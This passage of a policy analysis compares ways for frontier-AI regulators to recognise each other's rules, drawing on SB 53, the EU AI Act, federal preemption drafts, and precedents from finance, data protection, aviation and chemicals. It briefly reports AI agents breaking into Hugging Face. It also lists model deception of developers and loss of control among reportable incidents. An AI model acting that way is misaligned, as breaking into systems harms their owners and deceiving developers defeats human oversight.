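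Replacing "federal" with "federal, foreign or international" would not be enough to extend the clause to the EU AI Act or a treaty. Under the fourth step, California's attorney general would have to prove in a Californian court that a developer had broken European law, perhaps on a point that no European court had yet decided. A treaty addressed to governments might impose no duties on companies. An American state would also face constitutional limits that a national government does not. It cannot make an agreement with a foreign power without Congress's consent, and federal courts have struck down state laws that interfered with national foreign policy. A state that designated foreign law on its own would not be making an agreement, but it could expect a challenge if it recognised Chinese law and refused to recognise European law.

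### European recognition of assessors and standards

The EU AI Act recognises outside assessors and outside technical standards, but it has no clause under which obeying another country's AI law counts as obeying the Act.

A *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose, must check some high-risk AI systems against the Act before they can go on sale. Article 39 lets an organisation established under the law of a non-EU country do this work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country and the organisation meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges the European Commission to explore such agreements actively and connects them with the EU's commitments under world trade law. A recital explains a law's purpose but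 creates no duty by itself, so a foreign organisation could not use this one to force the Commission to negotiate.

Recognition under Article 39 covers test results only. A Korean laboratory authorised under it would check a system against European requirements. This would not directly help a frontier developer, because notified bodies assess high-risk systems, such as some biometric tools, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. A similar arrangement for frontier models would require a new article.

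Articles 40, 53 and 55 do apply to frontier models. They rely on a *presumption of conformity*, under which the regulator assumes that a provider complies with the law if it follows a particular technical standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard and, if satisfied with the finished text, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption then applies, but only to the duties that the standard covers. If a standard covered cybersecurity but not incident reporting, the provider would still have to show by other means that it reported incidents properly. The regulator can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the model does not comply.

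European standards bodies often adopt international standards as their own, so an international standard for testing frontier models could acquire legal effect in Europe without the AI Office having to trust any foreign regulator. However, this route is slow. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems, which they had been working on since 2023.

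The Code of Practice for general-purpose models serves in place of a harmonised standard until one exists. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must show that it has adequate alternative means of compliance. Meta did not sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither article prevents such a company from submitting its Californian safety framework as part of its evidence, but the AI Office would decide what the framework was worth, and the company would have no assurance in advance.

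### Displacing the state rule

Congress could eliminate the duplication by displacing the state laws, as section 121 of the discussion draft would have done for three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the section spared general laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. California would have had no designation to make or revoke. If the federal rules had proved weak, the state could only have waited out the three years or lobbied Congress.

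In the summary, the expiry date applies only to section 121. If Congress had done nothing when the three years ran out, the federal duties would have continued, the states would have regained their powers, and developers would again have faced two sets of rules. An expiry date like this puts pressure on Congress to review the arrangement but does not establish what would replace it.

The wording would also have caused litigation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that the draft's key phrase, "specifically regulating", appears in no existing preemption statute. A court could read it as displacing only laws that regulate AI development on their face, but he thinks a court would more probably look at what a state law does in practice. His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the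 Supreme Court struck down the ban because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

The sponsors themselves seem to have expected a fairly wide effect. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to affect two other California laws. It named parts of SB 942, on watermarks, and AB 2013, under which developers must tell the public in outline what data they trained on.

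Bullock nevertheless considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced. A federal department can write detailed rules and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, whereas California has no realistic way to make xAI expand a framework he describes as barebones. He would accept *one-to-one preemption*, in which a federal audit rule displaces state audit rules, a federal reporting rule displaces state reporting rules, and other state laws survive. He objects to the broad version mainly because it would block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he fears the country would be left with a framework written for the models of 2026. The three-year limit only partly meets this objection, because Congress could renew the ban without improving the rules.

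Saxena reports that most of the draft became 11 separate bills, which went to different committees. The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the sponsors had spent seven weeks on comments from interested groups and had narrowed the preemption. The bill is much closer to Bullock's one-to-one version. Section 9 displaces state rules only on the three subjects the bill itself regulates, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary includes no expiry date, although Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was still criticising a three-year provision in December.

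Even one-to-one preemption leaves gaps if the two laws cover different companies. SB 53 requires a safety framework from a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require one from a developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. A frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue and $900 million in AI spending over that period would owe a framework in California but not under the federal bill, so it would owe none at all if the federal bill displaced the state duty. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also raise the thresholds by rule, which would exempt more companies without a vote in Congress.

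The bill does leave the states a part in enforcement. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says a state attorney general may opt in to receive licensed auditors' reports on the largest developers, and may sue a developer that breaks the rules on those assessments. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The state must normally notify the US attorney general first, and it cannot sue a developer over violations that a federal case already covers. If the federal case comes second, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. California would thus lose the power to write the rule and keep a conditional power to enforce it, whereas it keeps both powers under SB 53's own clause.

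Under the floor preemption that Trahan outlined in November, the more protective law could vary by provision. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than the June draft's 15 days, but the draft's definition of an incident would have covered thefts of model weights that New York's law does not.

SB 53's clause would also be of little use under a federal floor. A floor leaves a state law in force only where it is stronger than the federal law, and the federal law will then often not be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state law. In those cases, the developer would have to comply with both. Substituted compliance would help only with small differences, such as a state deadline one day shorter than the federal one.

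Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of the new version was still unpublished on 29 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

### Fixed and moving references

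A clause that names an outside text should make clear which version applies. A *fixed reference* adopts the text as it stood on a particular date, while a *moving reference* also adopts later amendments.

Suppose California designates a federal rule with a 15-day reporting deadline, and the federal agency later extends the deadline to 30 days. With a fixed reference, a developer must still report within 15 days to comply with state law. With a moving reference, the state deadline also becomes 30 days, without any decision by California. If the agency instead cut the deadline to 72 hours, the state deadline would stay at 15 days under a fixed reference, but under a moving one, a developer who reported on day four could face a California penalty.

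SB 53 does not expressly specify whether a designation refers to a text as it stood on a fixed date or as later amended. The duty to revoke a designation when the conditions are no longer met suggests that later amendments count, because a text fixed on a past date would hardly stop meeting the conditions unless California changed its own rule. California's general rules on regulations suggest a fixed date, because they require an agency that incorporates an outside document to give the document's date, unless a statute obliges the agency to adopt later amendments too. A phrase such as "as amended from time to time" or "as in force on 1 January 2027" would have removed the doubt.

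The main objection to a moving reference is that it delegates lawmaking. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote SB 53, but not the officials of a foreign agency or the delegates to an international committee. Some American state courts have struck down statutes on delegation grounds because they adopted future changes in federal law. New York amended its constitution so that its income tax could follow federal definitions as Congress changed them.

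The US Supreme Court took a more relaxed view in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). Congress had made state crimes punishable on federal land such as military bases, including crimes the states might create later. The Court held that this was not an improper delegation, because Congress had itself decided that federal land should follow the law of the surrounding state and could reverse that decision at any time. The argument is less persuasive when a treaty committee amends a technical annex in private, because the legislature may not see what it has adopted or be able to react quickly.

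The drawback of a fixed reference is that someone has to update it. British ministers used to need new regulations whenever the International Maritime Organization amended its technical rules for ships, so Parliament changed the Merchant Shipping Act in 2015 to let regulations refer to international instruments as amended from time to time. The EU accepts this drawback in its system of standards. The Official Journal normally lists a dated edition of a standard, and a new edition brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it too.

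A drafter can also combine the two. The clause might adopt amendments automatically after 60 days unless the regulator rejects them first. Or it might let the technical annexes change while the main duties stay fixed, so that an international committee could update a test for biological risk but could not abolish incident reporting. Either design requires the regulator to read every amendment, so a regulator without the staff for that would be safer with a fixed text.

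### Trade-law limits on recognition

Recognising one country's rules gives its companies an advantage over those from other countries, so trade law regulates the practice. The relevant World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements are the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers only products. A company that sells access to a model over the internet looks like a supplier of services, whereas a medical scanner with a model inside it is a product. Governments have not settled how to classify every case in between, so a careful drafter would try to satisfy both agreements.

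Article VII of the GATS allows a country to recognise another's licences, certifications or requirements, by agreement or on its own initiative. If it acts by agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to join or to negotiate a comparable one. If it acts alone, it must let any other member try to show that its own requirements deserve recognition. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade, and it must notify the WTO.

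Suppose Brazil introduced a licence for frontier developers and accepted a British licence in its place. Brazil would not have to accept Japanese licences too, but it would have to give Japan a chance to argue that they should be accepted. Article VII concerns the authorisation, licensing and certification of suppliers, so it might not cover a law that only requires companies to publish documents and report accidents. The general GATS rule against favouring one member's services over another's would still apply. SB 53's clause raises little difficulty under either rule, because a developer from any country can use the designated federal text.

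The TBT Agreement imposes softer duties on governments that regulate products.

- Article 2.4 requires them to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.
- Article 2.7 requires them to give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil their own objectives.
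- Article 6 requires them to accept the results of other members' conformity assessments whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the procedures give equivalent assurance. They may first consult on the competence of the foreign bodies. The article also encourages negotiations on mutual recognition.

A regulator can comply with Article 2.7 by considering a request seriously and then refusing it. The regulator would be wise to record its reasons, since an unexplained refusal is harder to defend in a dispute. Article 2.4 is stricter, but it applies only to international standards, and not every text agreed by several countries is one. In *US – Tuna II*, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that a standard for dolphin-safe tuna did not qualify, partly because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A standard written by a closed group of countries that host frontier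 developers could fail to qualify for the same reason.

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act came close to this problem. Section 411 directed two federal agencies to form coalitions with like-minded governments on AI standards, and excluded China unless the US trade representative certified that it complied with WTO rules. The draft provided for cooperation rather than recognition, and gave the coalition's standards no special status in American law. But if a later statute recognised rules only from coalition members, an excluded country could argue that the GATS entitled it to a hearing. The United States might then invoke the national security exceptions.

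The safest recognition clause for trade purposes sets out criteria and a procedure for any country to apply, and leaves the names of recognised countries to a separate list that the regulator can change.

### Choosing a form

A drafter can combine several of the forms below. For example, a clause could designate a foreign reporting rule by moving reference and accept foreign test results under a separate agreement.

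| Form | Example | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated outside rule that developers may choose | SB 53, incident reports | One report is enough; the state keeps its penalty and can revoke | The state may never see the reports; nobody may notice that the outside rule has weakened; cautious developers file twice |
| Approved foreign assessors | EU AI Act, Article 39 | Saves a second test while home requirements stay in force | Needs an international agreement first; does not cover general-purpose models |
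| Presumption of conformity | EU AI Act, Articles 40, 53 and 55 | The regulator chooses the standard and can rebut the presumption; international standards can qualify | Standards arrive late and may cover only some duties |
| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Faster to write than a standard; leaves room for other methods | Brings no presumption; companies can refuse to sign |
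| Displacement with an expiry date | Great American AI Act draft | One national rulebook and a better-resourced regulator | States cannot respond to new risks; courts must define "development"; duplication may return on expiry |
| Federal floor | FRONTIER Act outline of November 2026 | Stronger state protections survive | Someone must rank the laws; duplication remains wherever a state is stricter |
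| Fixed reference | Dated standards in the EU's Official Journal | The legislature knows exactly what it has adopted | The text goes out of date, and developers may have to satisfy two versions |
| Moving reference | British shipping regulations | Keeps pace with the outside text | Outsiders can weaken domestic law before the regulator reacts |

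## Judging whether another scheme is equivalent

Most recognition clauses depend on someone finding that the outside scheme is good enough. Under California's clause, a federal text must be "substantially equivalent". The American derivatives regulator looks for "comparable" foreign rules, and European judges require "essentially equivalent" data protection. None of these phrases specifies what an official should compare.

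Suppose a country wants to know whether its neighbour's drink-driving law is as strict as its own. It could compare the texts and find that both set a limit of 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. It could compare outcomes by counting the deaths drunk drivers cause in each country. Or it could look at enforcement by checking how many drivers the neighbour's police test.

Any of these can mislead. An identical law does little if the police never stop anyone, and a country with a differently worded law may have equally safe roads. Death counts depend on taxis, road design and drinking habits as well as on the law, and they don't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Police who stop many drivers may still be enforcing a limit that is far too high.

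### Comparing rules for swap dealers

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, has made such comparisons since 2013. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended its authority to dealers in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest for interest that follows the market. This authority covers foreign dealers with enough American business, so a bank in Paris could face both American and European rules on the same trades.

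The CFTC offered these dealers substituted compliance. Its *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) lists four factors: how comprehensive the foreign rule is, its scope and aims, how thoroughly the foreign regulator supervises firms, and whether the home authorities have the legal power to enforce that supervision. For each American rule, the CFTC stated the objective, described the European provisions on the same subject, and decided whether those provisions would achieve that objective.

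| American rule | European counterpart | Finding | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief compliance officer, who reports yearly | Similar officer and yearly report | Comparable, except for the report to the CFTC | Certify the European report and send it to the CFTC, generally in English |
| Keep records of swaps for five years after they end | Similar duty | Comparable, except for American access | Open the records to the CFTC, the Justice Department and US banking regulators |
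| Limit and stress-test the risks of cleared trades | General duties, with less detail | Comparable | None specific to this rule |
| Avoid certain restrictive terms in clearing contracts | None found | No determination | American rule still applies |

This approach was largely a comparison of texts, although the CFTC called it "outcome-based". The three commissioners who voted for the determination said they had compared each provision's intended outcome with the CFTC's own objectives. They did not measure whether European dealers managed risk as well as American ones. The CFTC also relied mainly on the description of EU law in the application from the European Commission and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). It warned that a determination might become invalid if the description was wrong or the law changed materially.

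Both conditions in the table concern information. The CFTC would accept European rules on keeping records, but it would not accept a European inspector's access to those records as a substitute for its own. It also let a dealer follow European law in place of the American rule only if European law already bound that dealer.

The Europeans applied on 7 May 2013, updated their application in August and corrected it in November. The CFTC decided on 20 December, one day before a temporary exemption for foreign dealers was due to expire (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *CFTC Issues Cross-Border Substituted Compliance Determinations*, 2014). It also approved determinations for Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland on 20 December, although CFTC (2013) lists only the EU and Japan as receiving substituted compliance for rules on individual transactions.

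Scott O'Malia, the only commissioner to vote no, thought the deadline had damaged the work. The CFTC had not finished the agreements with foreign regulators that were supposed to settle access to records and on-site visits, and the full commission had seen the foreign regulators' comments only a few days earlier. He also objected to comparing rules one by one. Derivatives regulators had agreed internationally to compare broad categories, yet the CFTC accepted some of Japan's detailed requirements for trading documents and left out others in the same regulation.

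O'Malia's preferred method suits rules that reduce the same risk by different means. If one country requires dealers to hold more capital and another requires them to collect more collateral, a rule-by-rule comparison would show a gap on each side even if both systems were equally safe. O'Malia's method suits incident reporting less well, because more reports of one kind of incident cannot make up for missing reports of another.

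The CFTC could not judge foreign capital rules in 2013 because it had not finished its own, which it adopted in 2020. After three trade associations applied on behalf of dealers in the EU, the CFTC published a request for comment in June 2023. A year later, CFTC (2024) announced determinations for Japan, Mexico, the EU and the United Kingdom. A statement published in the Federal Register just before the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024) described efforts "spanning over a decade". According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers*, the EU order covered dealers under the EU's main capital rules but not those under a separate regime for investment firms, so the CFTC later had to make another order.

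### Three years on clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative and pays if one of them defaults. It collects collateral, called margin, from both to protect itself. American and European clearing houses wanted to serve customers on both sides of the Atlantic, so the US and the EU each had to judge the other's rules.

Much of the dispute concerned margin. For exchange-traded derivatives, European rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, and American rules only one. The European rule was stricter on paper, but American clearing houses collected margin on each client's position separately, whereas European ones could offset the positions of clients in a pooled account against each other.

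Suppose one client has bought 100 futures contracts and another has sold 80, and that a contract's price could move by $1,000 in one day or about $1,400 in two. The American method collects $1,000 on each of the 180 positions, or $180,000. The European method offsets the positions, leaving 20, and collects $1,400 on each, or $28,000. If both clients had bought, however, the European method would collect $252,000, while the American method would still collect $180,000. So which method is stricter depends on what the clients hold.

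The two sides announced an agreement in February 2016. According to CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016), it followed more than three years of discussion and a detailed analysis of both sets of rules and of the clearing houses' financial resources. An American clearing house could serve European customers under American rules if its own internal rules ensured three things:

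- It collected two days' margin on clearing members' own exchange-traded positions, where the American practice of charging each client separately gave no extra protection.
- Its margin models included measures against procyclicality, the tendency to demand much more collateral in a crisis and so make the crisis worse.
- It held enough resources to survive the default of the two members that would cause it the largest losses.

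The conditions did not apply to American farm derivatives traded and cleared within the United States. The European side accepted that these contracts mattered to American farmers and had few links with the rest of the financial system.

In return, CFTC staff would propose to find "a majority" of EU requirements comparable. Gibson Dunn (2016) asked which requirements were not comparable. The European Commission adopted its decision on 15 March (Katten, *European Commission Adopts Equivalence Decision in Regards to US CFTC-Registered CCPs*, 2016), three months before EU law began to require central clearing of some interest-rate contracts.

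Both sides had based their rules on the same international principles, but the talks still took three years because those principles lacked detail on how to calculate margin. The two sides promised to work for more detailed principles. Meanwhile, ESMA had consulted on letting European clearing houses use a client-margin standard similar to the American one, so the negotiation over equivalence also produced some harmonisation. Frontier AI regulators would start with less common ground, since they have no agreed international standard for measuring a model's dangerous capabilities.

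### "Essentially equivalent" data protection

The CFTC could decide for itself how similar foreign rules had to be to its own. The European Commission has less freedom when it judges foreign data protection, because the European Court of Justice can overrule it and has done so twice.

EU law generally bars companies from sending personal data abroad unless the Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, or the companies use safeguards such as standard contracts that the Commission has approved. In 2000 the Commission made such a finding for Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of his data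 to the United States.

The Court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, in *Schrems I*. It held that adequate protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, and effective in practice. Under Safe Harbor, US security requirements overrode the companies' promises, and Europeans had no legal remedy against American surveillance. The Commission had not made proper findings on either problem.

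Its second attempt, the Privacy Shield of 2016, added written assurances from American officials and an ombudsperson in the State Department. The Court struck it down too, in *Schrems II* in July 2020. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies. Companies that relied on the Privacy Shield got no transition period.

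WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both invalidations to American surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. Neither depended on whether Facebook or any other participant had kept its promises. An equivalence decision can therefore fail because of a law on a different subject. For example, if a European regulator accepted Californian reports of AI incidents, an American secrecy law that stopped developers from reporting cyberattacks would undermine that decision even if SB 53 stayed the same.

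The Commission adopted its third decision, on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order limiting surveillance and had created a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department to hear complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices companies that join the scheme. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). It found the review court sufficiently independent, and held that bulk collection of data did not need approval in advance if a court could review it afterwards.

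Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, expected a hearing by the end of 2026 at the earliest.

A different problem arose while the appeal was pending. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so the description of the FTC in the Commission's 2023 decision is no longer true. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) quotes that decision, which described the FTC as independent because the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

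noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the 2023 decision and argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the whole structure has collapsed. It points out that the EU treaties themselves require independent oversight of data protection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, was more cautious. On 31 July it asked the Commission to examine whether the ruling affected the decision's validity, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

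Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides defended the framework in November 2026. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC still had the power to enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint reached it only after several other stages had failed. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned companies' conduct rather than government access to data, and that the Commission's review was ongoing.

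Greenstein's argument shows that enforcement may continue in practice, but it does not answer the legal objection that an enforcer whom the president can dismiss is not independent. However, essential equivalence does not require a copy of European institutions, and the Court has not decided whether it requires protection from dismissal. Latombe's appeal may not settle the matter, because EU courts hearing an action for annulment normally judge a decision on the facts when it was adopted, and this one was adopted in 2023. Schrems told a reporter in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based on *Slaughter*, but he had not filed it by 19 November. The framework remains in force, with more than 3,700 participants.

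A regulator making an equivalence decision for AI could separately list the facts that the decision depends on, such as who can dismiss the foreign regulator's head. If one of those facts changed, the regulator would know to review its decision.

### Rating the regulator

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Afterward, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to examine whether foreign aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, met the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The FAA has published ratings since 1994. Category 1 means a country's authority meets the ICAO standards for safety oversight, and Category 2 means it does not.

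The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists the eight elements its assessors examine: legislation, detailed regulations, an authority with oversight functions, qualified technical staff, guidance and tools, licensing and approval, surveillance, and the resolution of safety concerns. A country with good legislation can still fail if it employs too few inspectors or never makes airlines correct the faults inspectors find. Airlines from a country that fails, which is rated Category 2, may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. In April 2025, the program placed Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in that category.

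ICAO audits countries against the same eight elements and publishes the results, but leaves other states to decide how to respond to a low score. The FAA treats adverse ICAO findings as a reason to reassess a country. Under the policy in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*, the FAA may also use information from another reliable source in place of its own assessment.

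Ratings also go out of date. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA said that, in its experience, an assessment was unreliable after two years without oversight contact with the foreign authority. It therefore decided to remove inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four. It also decided that when it notifies a country of serious concerns, it will hold that country's flights at current levels and stop accepting its safety approvals until the reassessment is complete. A relying regulator can likewise stop extending recognition while it investigates.

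The FAA's first assessments found two-thirds of authorities deficient. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA presents as evidence that the programme works. Publishing bad ratings probably did push some governments to improve, but the two figures cover different groups of countries. Countries without airlines that fly to the United States drop off the list, and these may include many with weak authorities.

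A good rating also doesn't show that an authority will decide well. Foreign authorities trusted the FAA, but it missed a fatal fault in the Boeing 737 MAX.

Most of the FAA's list can be adapted into questions for a foreign AI regulator, such as how many of its staff can interpret a test of a model's cyber capabilities, whether it can demand a developer's logs, and how long the last company took to fix a problem the regulator found. California could offer little evidence on these points so far. SB 53's section on incidents requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer. The EU's AI Office can request information and evaluate models, but it has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so it also has hardly any enforcement record to assess.

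### Californian and European incident reports, line by line

California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both require developers to report serious accidents, and both contain a 15-day deadline. The table compares the two duties, with SB 53's taken from the text in CounselStack and the act's definitions.

| Point | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | European report in place of Californian? | Californian report in place of European? | Condition that would close the gap |
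|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage) | Yes, from listed causes such as weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, as death or serious harm | Yes | Yes | Meet the shorter deadline |
| Fewer deaths or injuries | Only from loss of control, or from unauthorised access to weights | Any death or serious harm to health to which the model led | Mostly | No | To California, add lesser injuries from the listed causes; to the EU, add all other deaths and serious harm |
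| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes | Not needed | No | Report the theft to the AI Office |
| Deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Yes | Doubtful until harm follows | No | Not needed | Report the deception to California |
| Smaller harm to infrastructure, rights, property or environment | No | Yes, if serious | Not needed | No | Report the harm to the AI Office |
| Model in internal use only | Yes | Generally no; the AI Act covers models on the EU market | No | Not needed | Keep the Californian duty for these models |
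| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, if both clocks start together | Only in the 15-day group | Apply the shorter deadline, from the earlier date |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline | No | Not needed | Keep the 24-hour alert |
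| Content | Date, reasons, short statement, whether use was internal; updates optional | Fuller account with causes and remedies; updates every four weeks and a final report | Yes, if it mentions internal use | No | Use the European form with one extra question |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No | No | Send every report to both |
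| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state public records law | Officials must protect confidential information | Only if the exemption covers it | Only under EU protection | Extend each side's protection to the shared form |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | No | No | Each authority keeps its own |

A European report could replace most Californian reports, but if Californian reports replaced European ones, the AI Office would not learn about many events. Suppose a developer loses control of a model on sale in both places and discovers on 1 March that this has caused a death. The European report is due by 11 March and the Californian one by 16 March, so one report that reaches both authorities by 11 March could satisfy both rules. If thieves instead copied the model's weights and nobody was hurt, the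 European report would be due by 6 March and California would not require one.

This suggests that California should make a one-sided equivalence decision, with separate duties for deception, internal models and imminent danger. Mutual recognition would give the AI Office too little in return.

Another difficulty is that the Code is voluntary, so under a rule like the CFTC's for swap dealers, no developer could substitute the Code's deadlines for domestic law. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report "without undue delay" under the AI Act, but it is not bound by the Code's deadlines of two, five and ten days. California could solve this by treating the Code like designated federal guidance, which becomes binding on a developer that opts in.

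The AI Office could not count on California to forward reports, because SB 53 lets the state share them with other Californian bodies and the federal government but does not mention foreign authorities. The AI Act does allow the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. Until both sides have such powers, the developer should send a copy to each regulator itself.

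A regulator can test how much these gaps matter by applying both texts to real incidents. California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so there is a good argument that it would have required a report within five days if the models involved were on the EU market. The regulator would learn more about equivalence from twenty such cases than from the shared 15-day deadline.

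### When each developer writes its own rules

Incident reporting is the easier duty to compare because the law specifies what developers must report. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what it will do about them, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. Two companies could both comply even if one refuses to release a model that helps a biology student make a known virus and the other refuses only if the model helps an expert design a new one.

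Comparing statutes would show only that both countries require a document. A judgment of equivalence can also go out of date without any change in the law, because a Californian developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement records might mislead too, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that promised very little would rarely break it.

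The CFTC faced a milder version of this problem in 2013, when European rules on the risks of cleared trades were less detailed than its own. The agency accepted them partly because the applicants stated what the general duties would require in practice, including weekly stress tests. Nobody could make a similar statement for every developer in California.

The clearing-house agreement offers a better model. The European Commission judged American law as a whole but made recognition conditional on each clearing house's internal rules, and ESMA then recognised the houses individually. An AI regulator could do the same, since so few companies train models above 10^26 operations. The AI Office might accept a developer's Californian framework if it sets a threshold for each of the four main risks in the Code (biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation)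 and commits the developer to specific action when a model reaches a threshold. The Office could also require 30 days' notice before the developer weakens any of these commitments, so that it has time to withdraw its acceptance.

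## Accepting another body's tests, audits and inspections

A safety framework is a set of promises, so even if the AI Office accepted a Californian framework, it would need evidence that the model stayed below the framework's thresholds. It would also have to decide whose tests to trust. Regulators of chemicals, medical devices, medicines and nuclear material have faced this problem for decades and have found ways to use other people's evidence while making their own decisions.

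### Chemicals

Suppose a Japanese laboratory feeds a new pesticide to rats and finds that high doses damage their livers. If the laboratory followed the rules of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, French officials must accept the study as evidence. They may still set a lower limit for residues in food than Japan does, or refuse to approve the pesticide.

This system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, rests on a binding OECD decision of 1981. OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) gives three conditions under which a country must accept a foreign study:

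- The laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines, which specify how to run each test, and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover matters such as calibrating equipment and archiving results.
- A national monitoring authority inspected the laboratory.
- The OECD successfully evaluated that national authority.

The guidance leaves the scientific interpretation of the data and the assessment of risk to each country.

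Most national authorities inspect their laboratories every two or three years. They post the results on a protected website, so an official in Paris can look up a laboratory in Osaka without contacting the Japanese authority. An inspection binds other countries only if the laboratory is in the inspectors' own country. If Dutch inspectors approve a laboratory in a country outside the system, France can ignore the approval.

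Inspectors from other countries also visit each national authority every ten years, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. During the pandemic, the OECD postponed all the visits planned for 2020 and 2021. Companies provide another check, because they can complain to the OECD when a country rejects a study it should have accepted.

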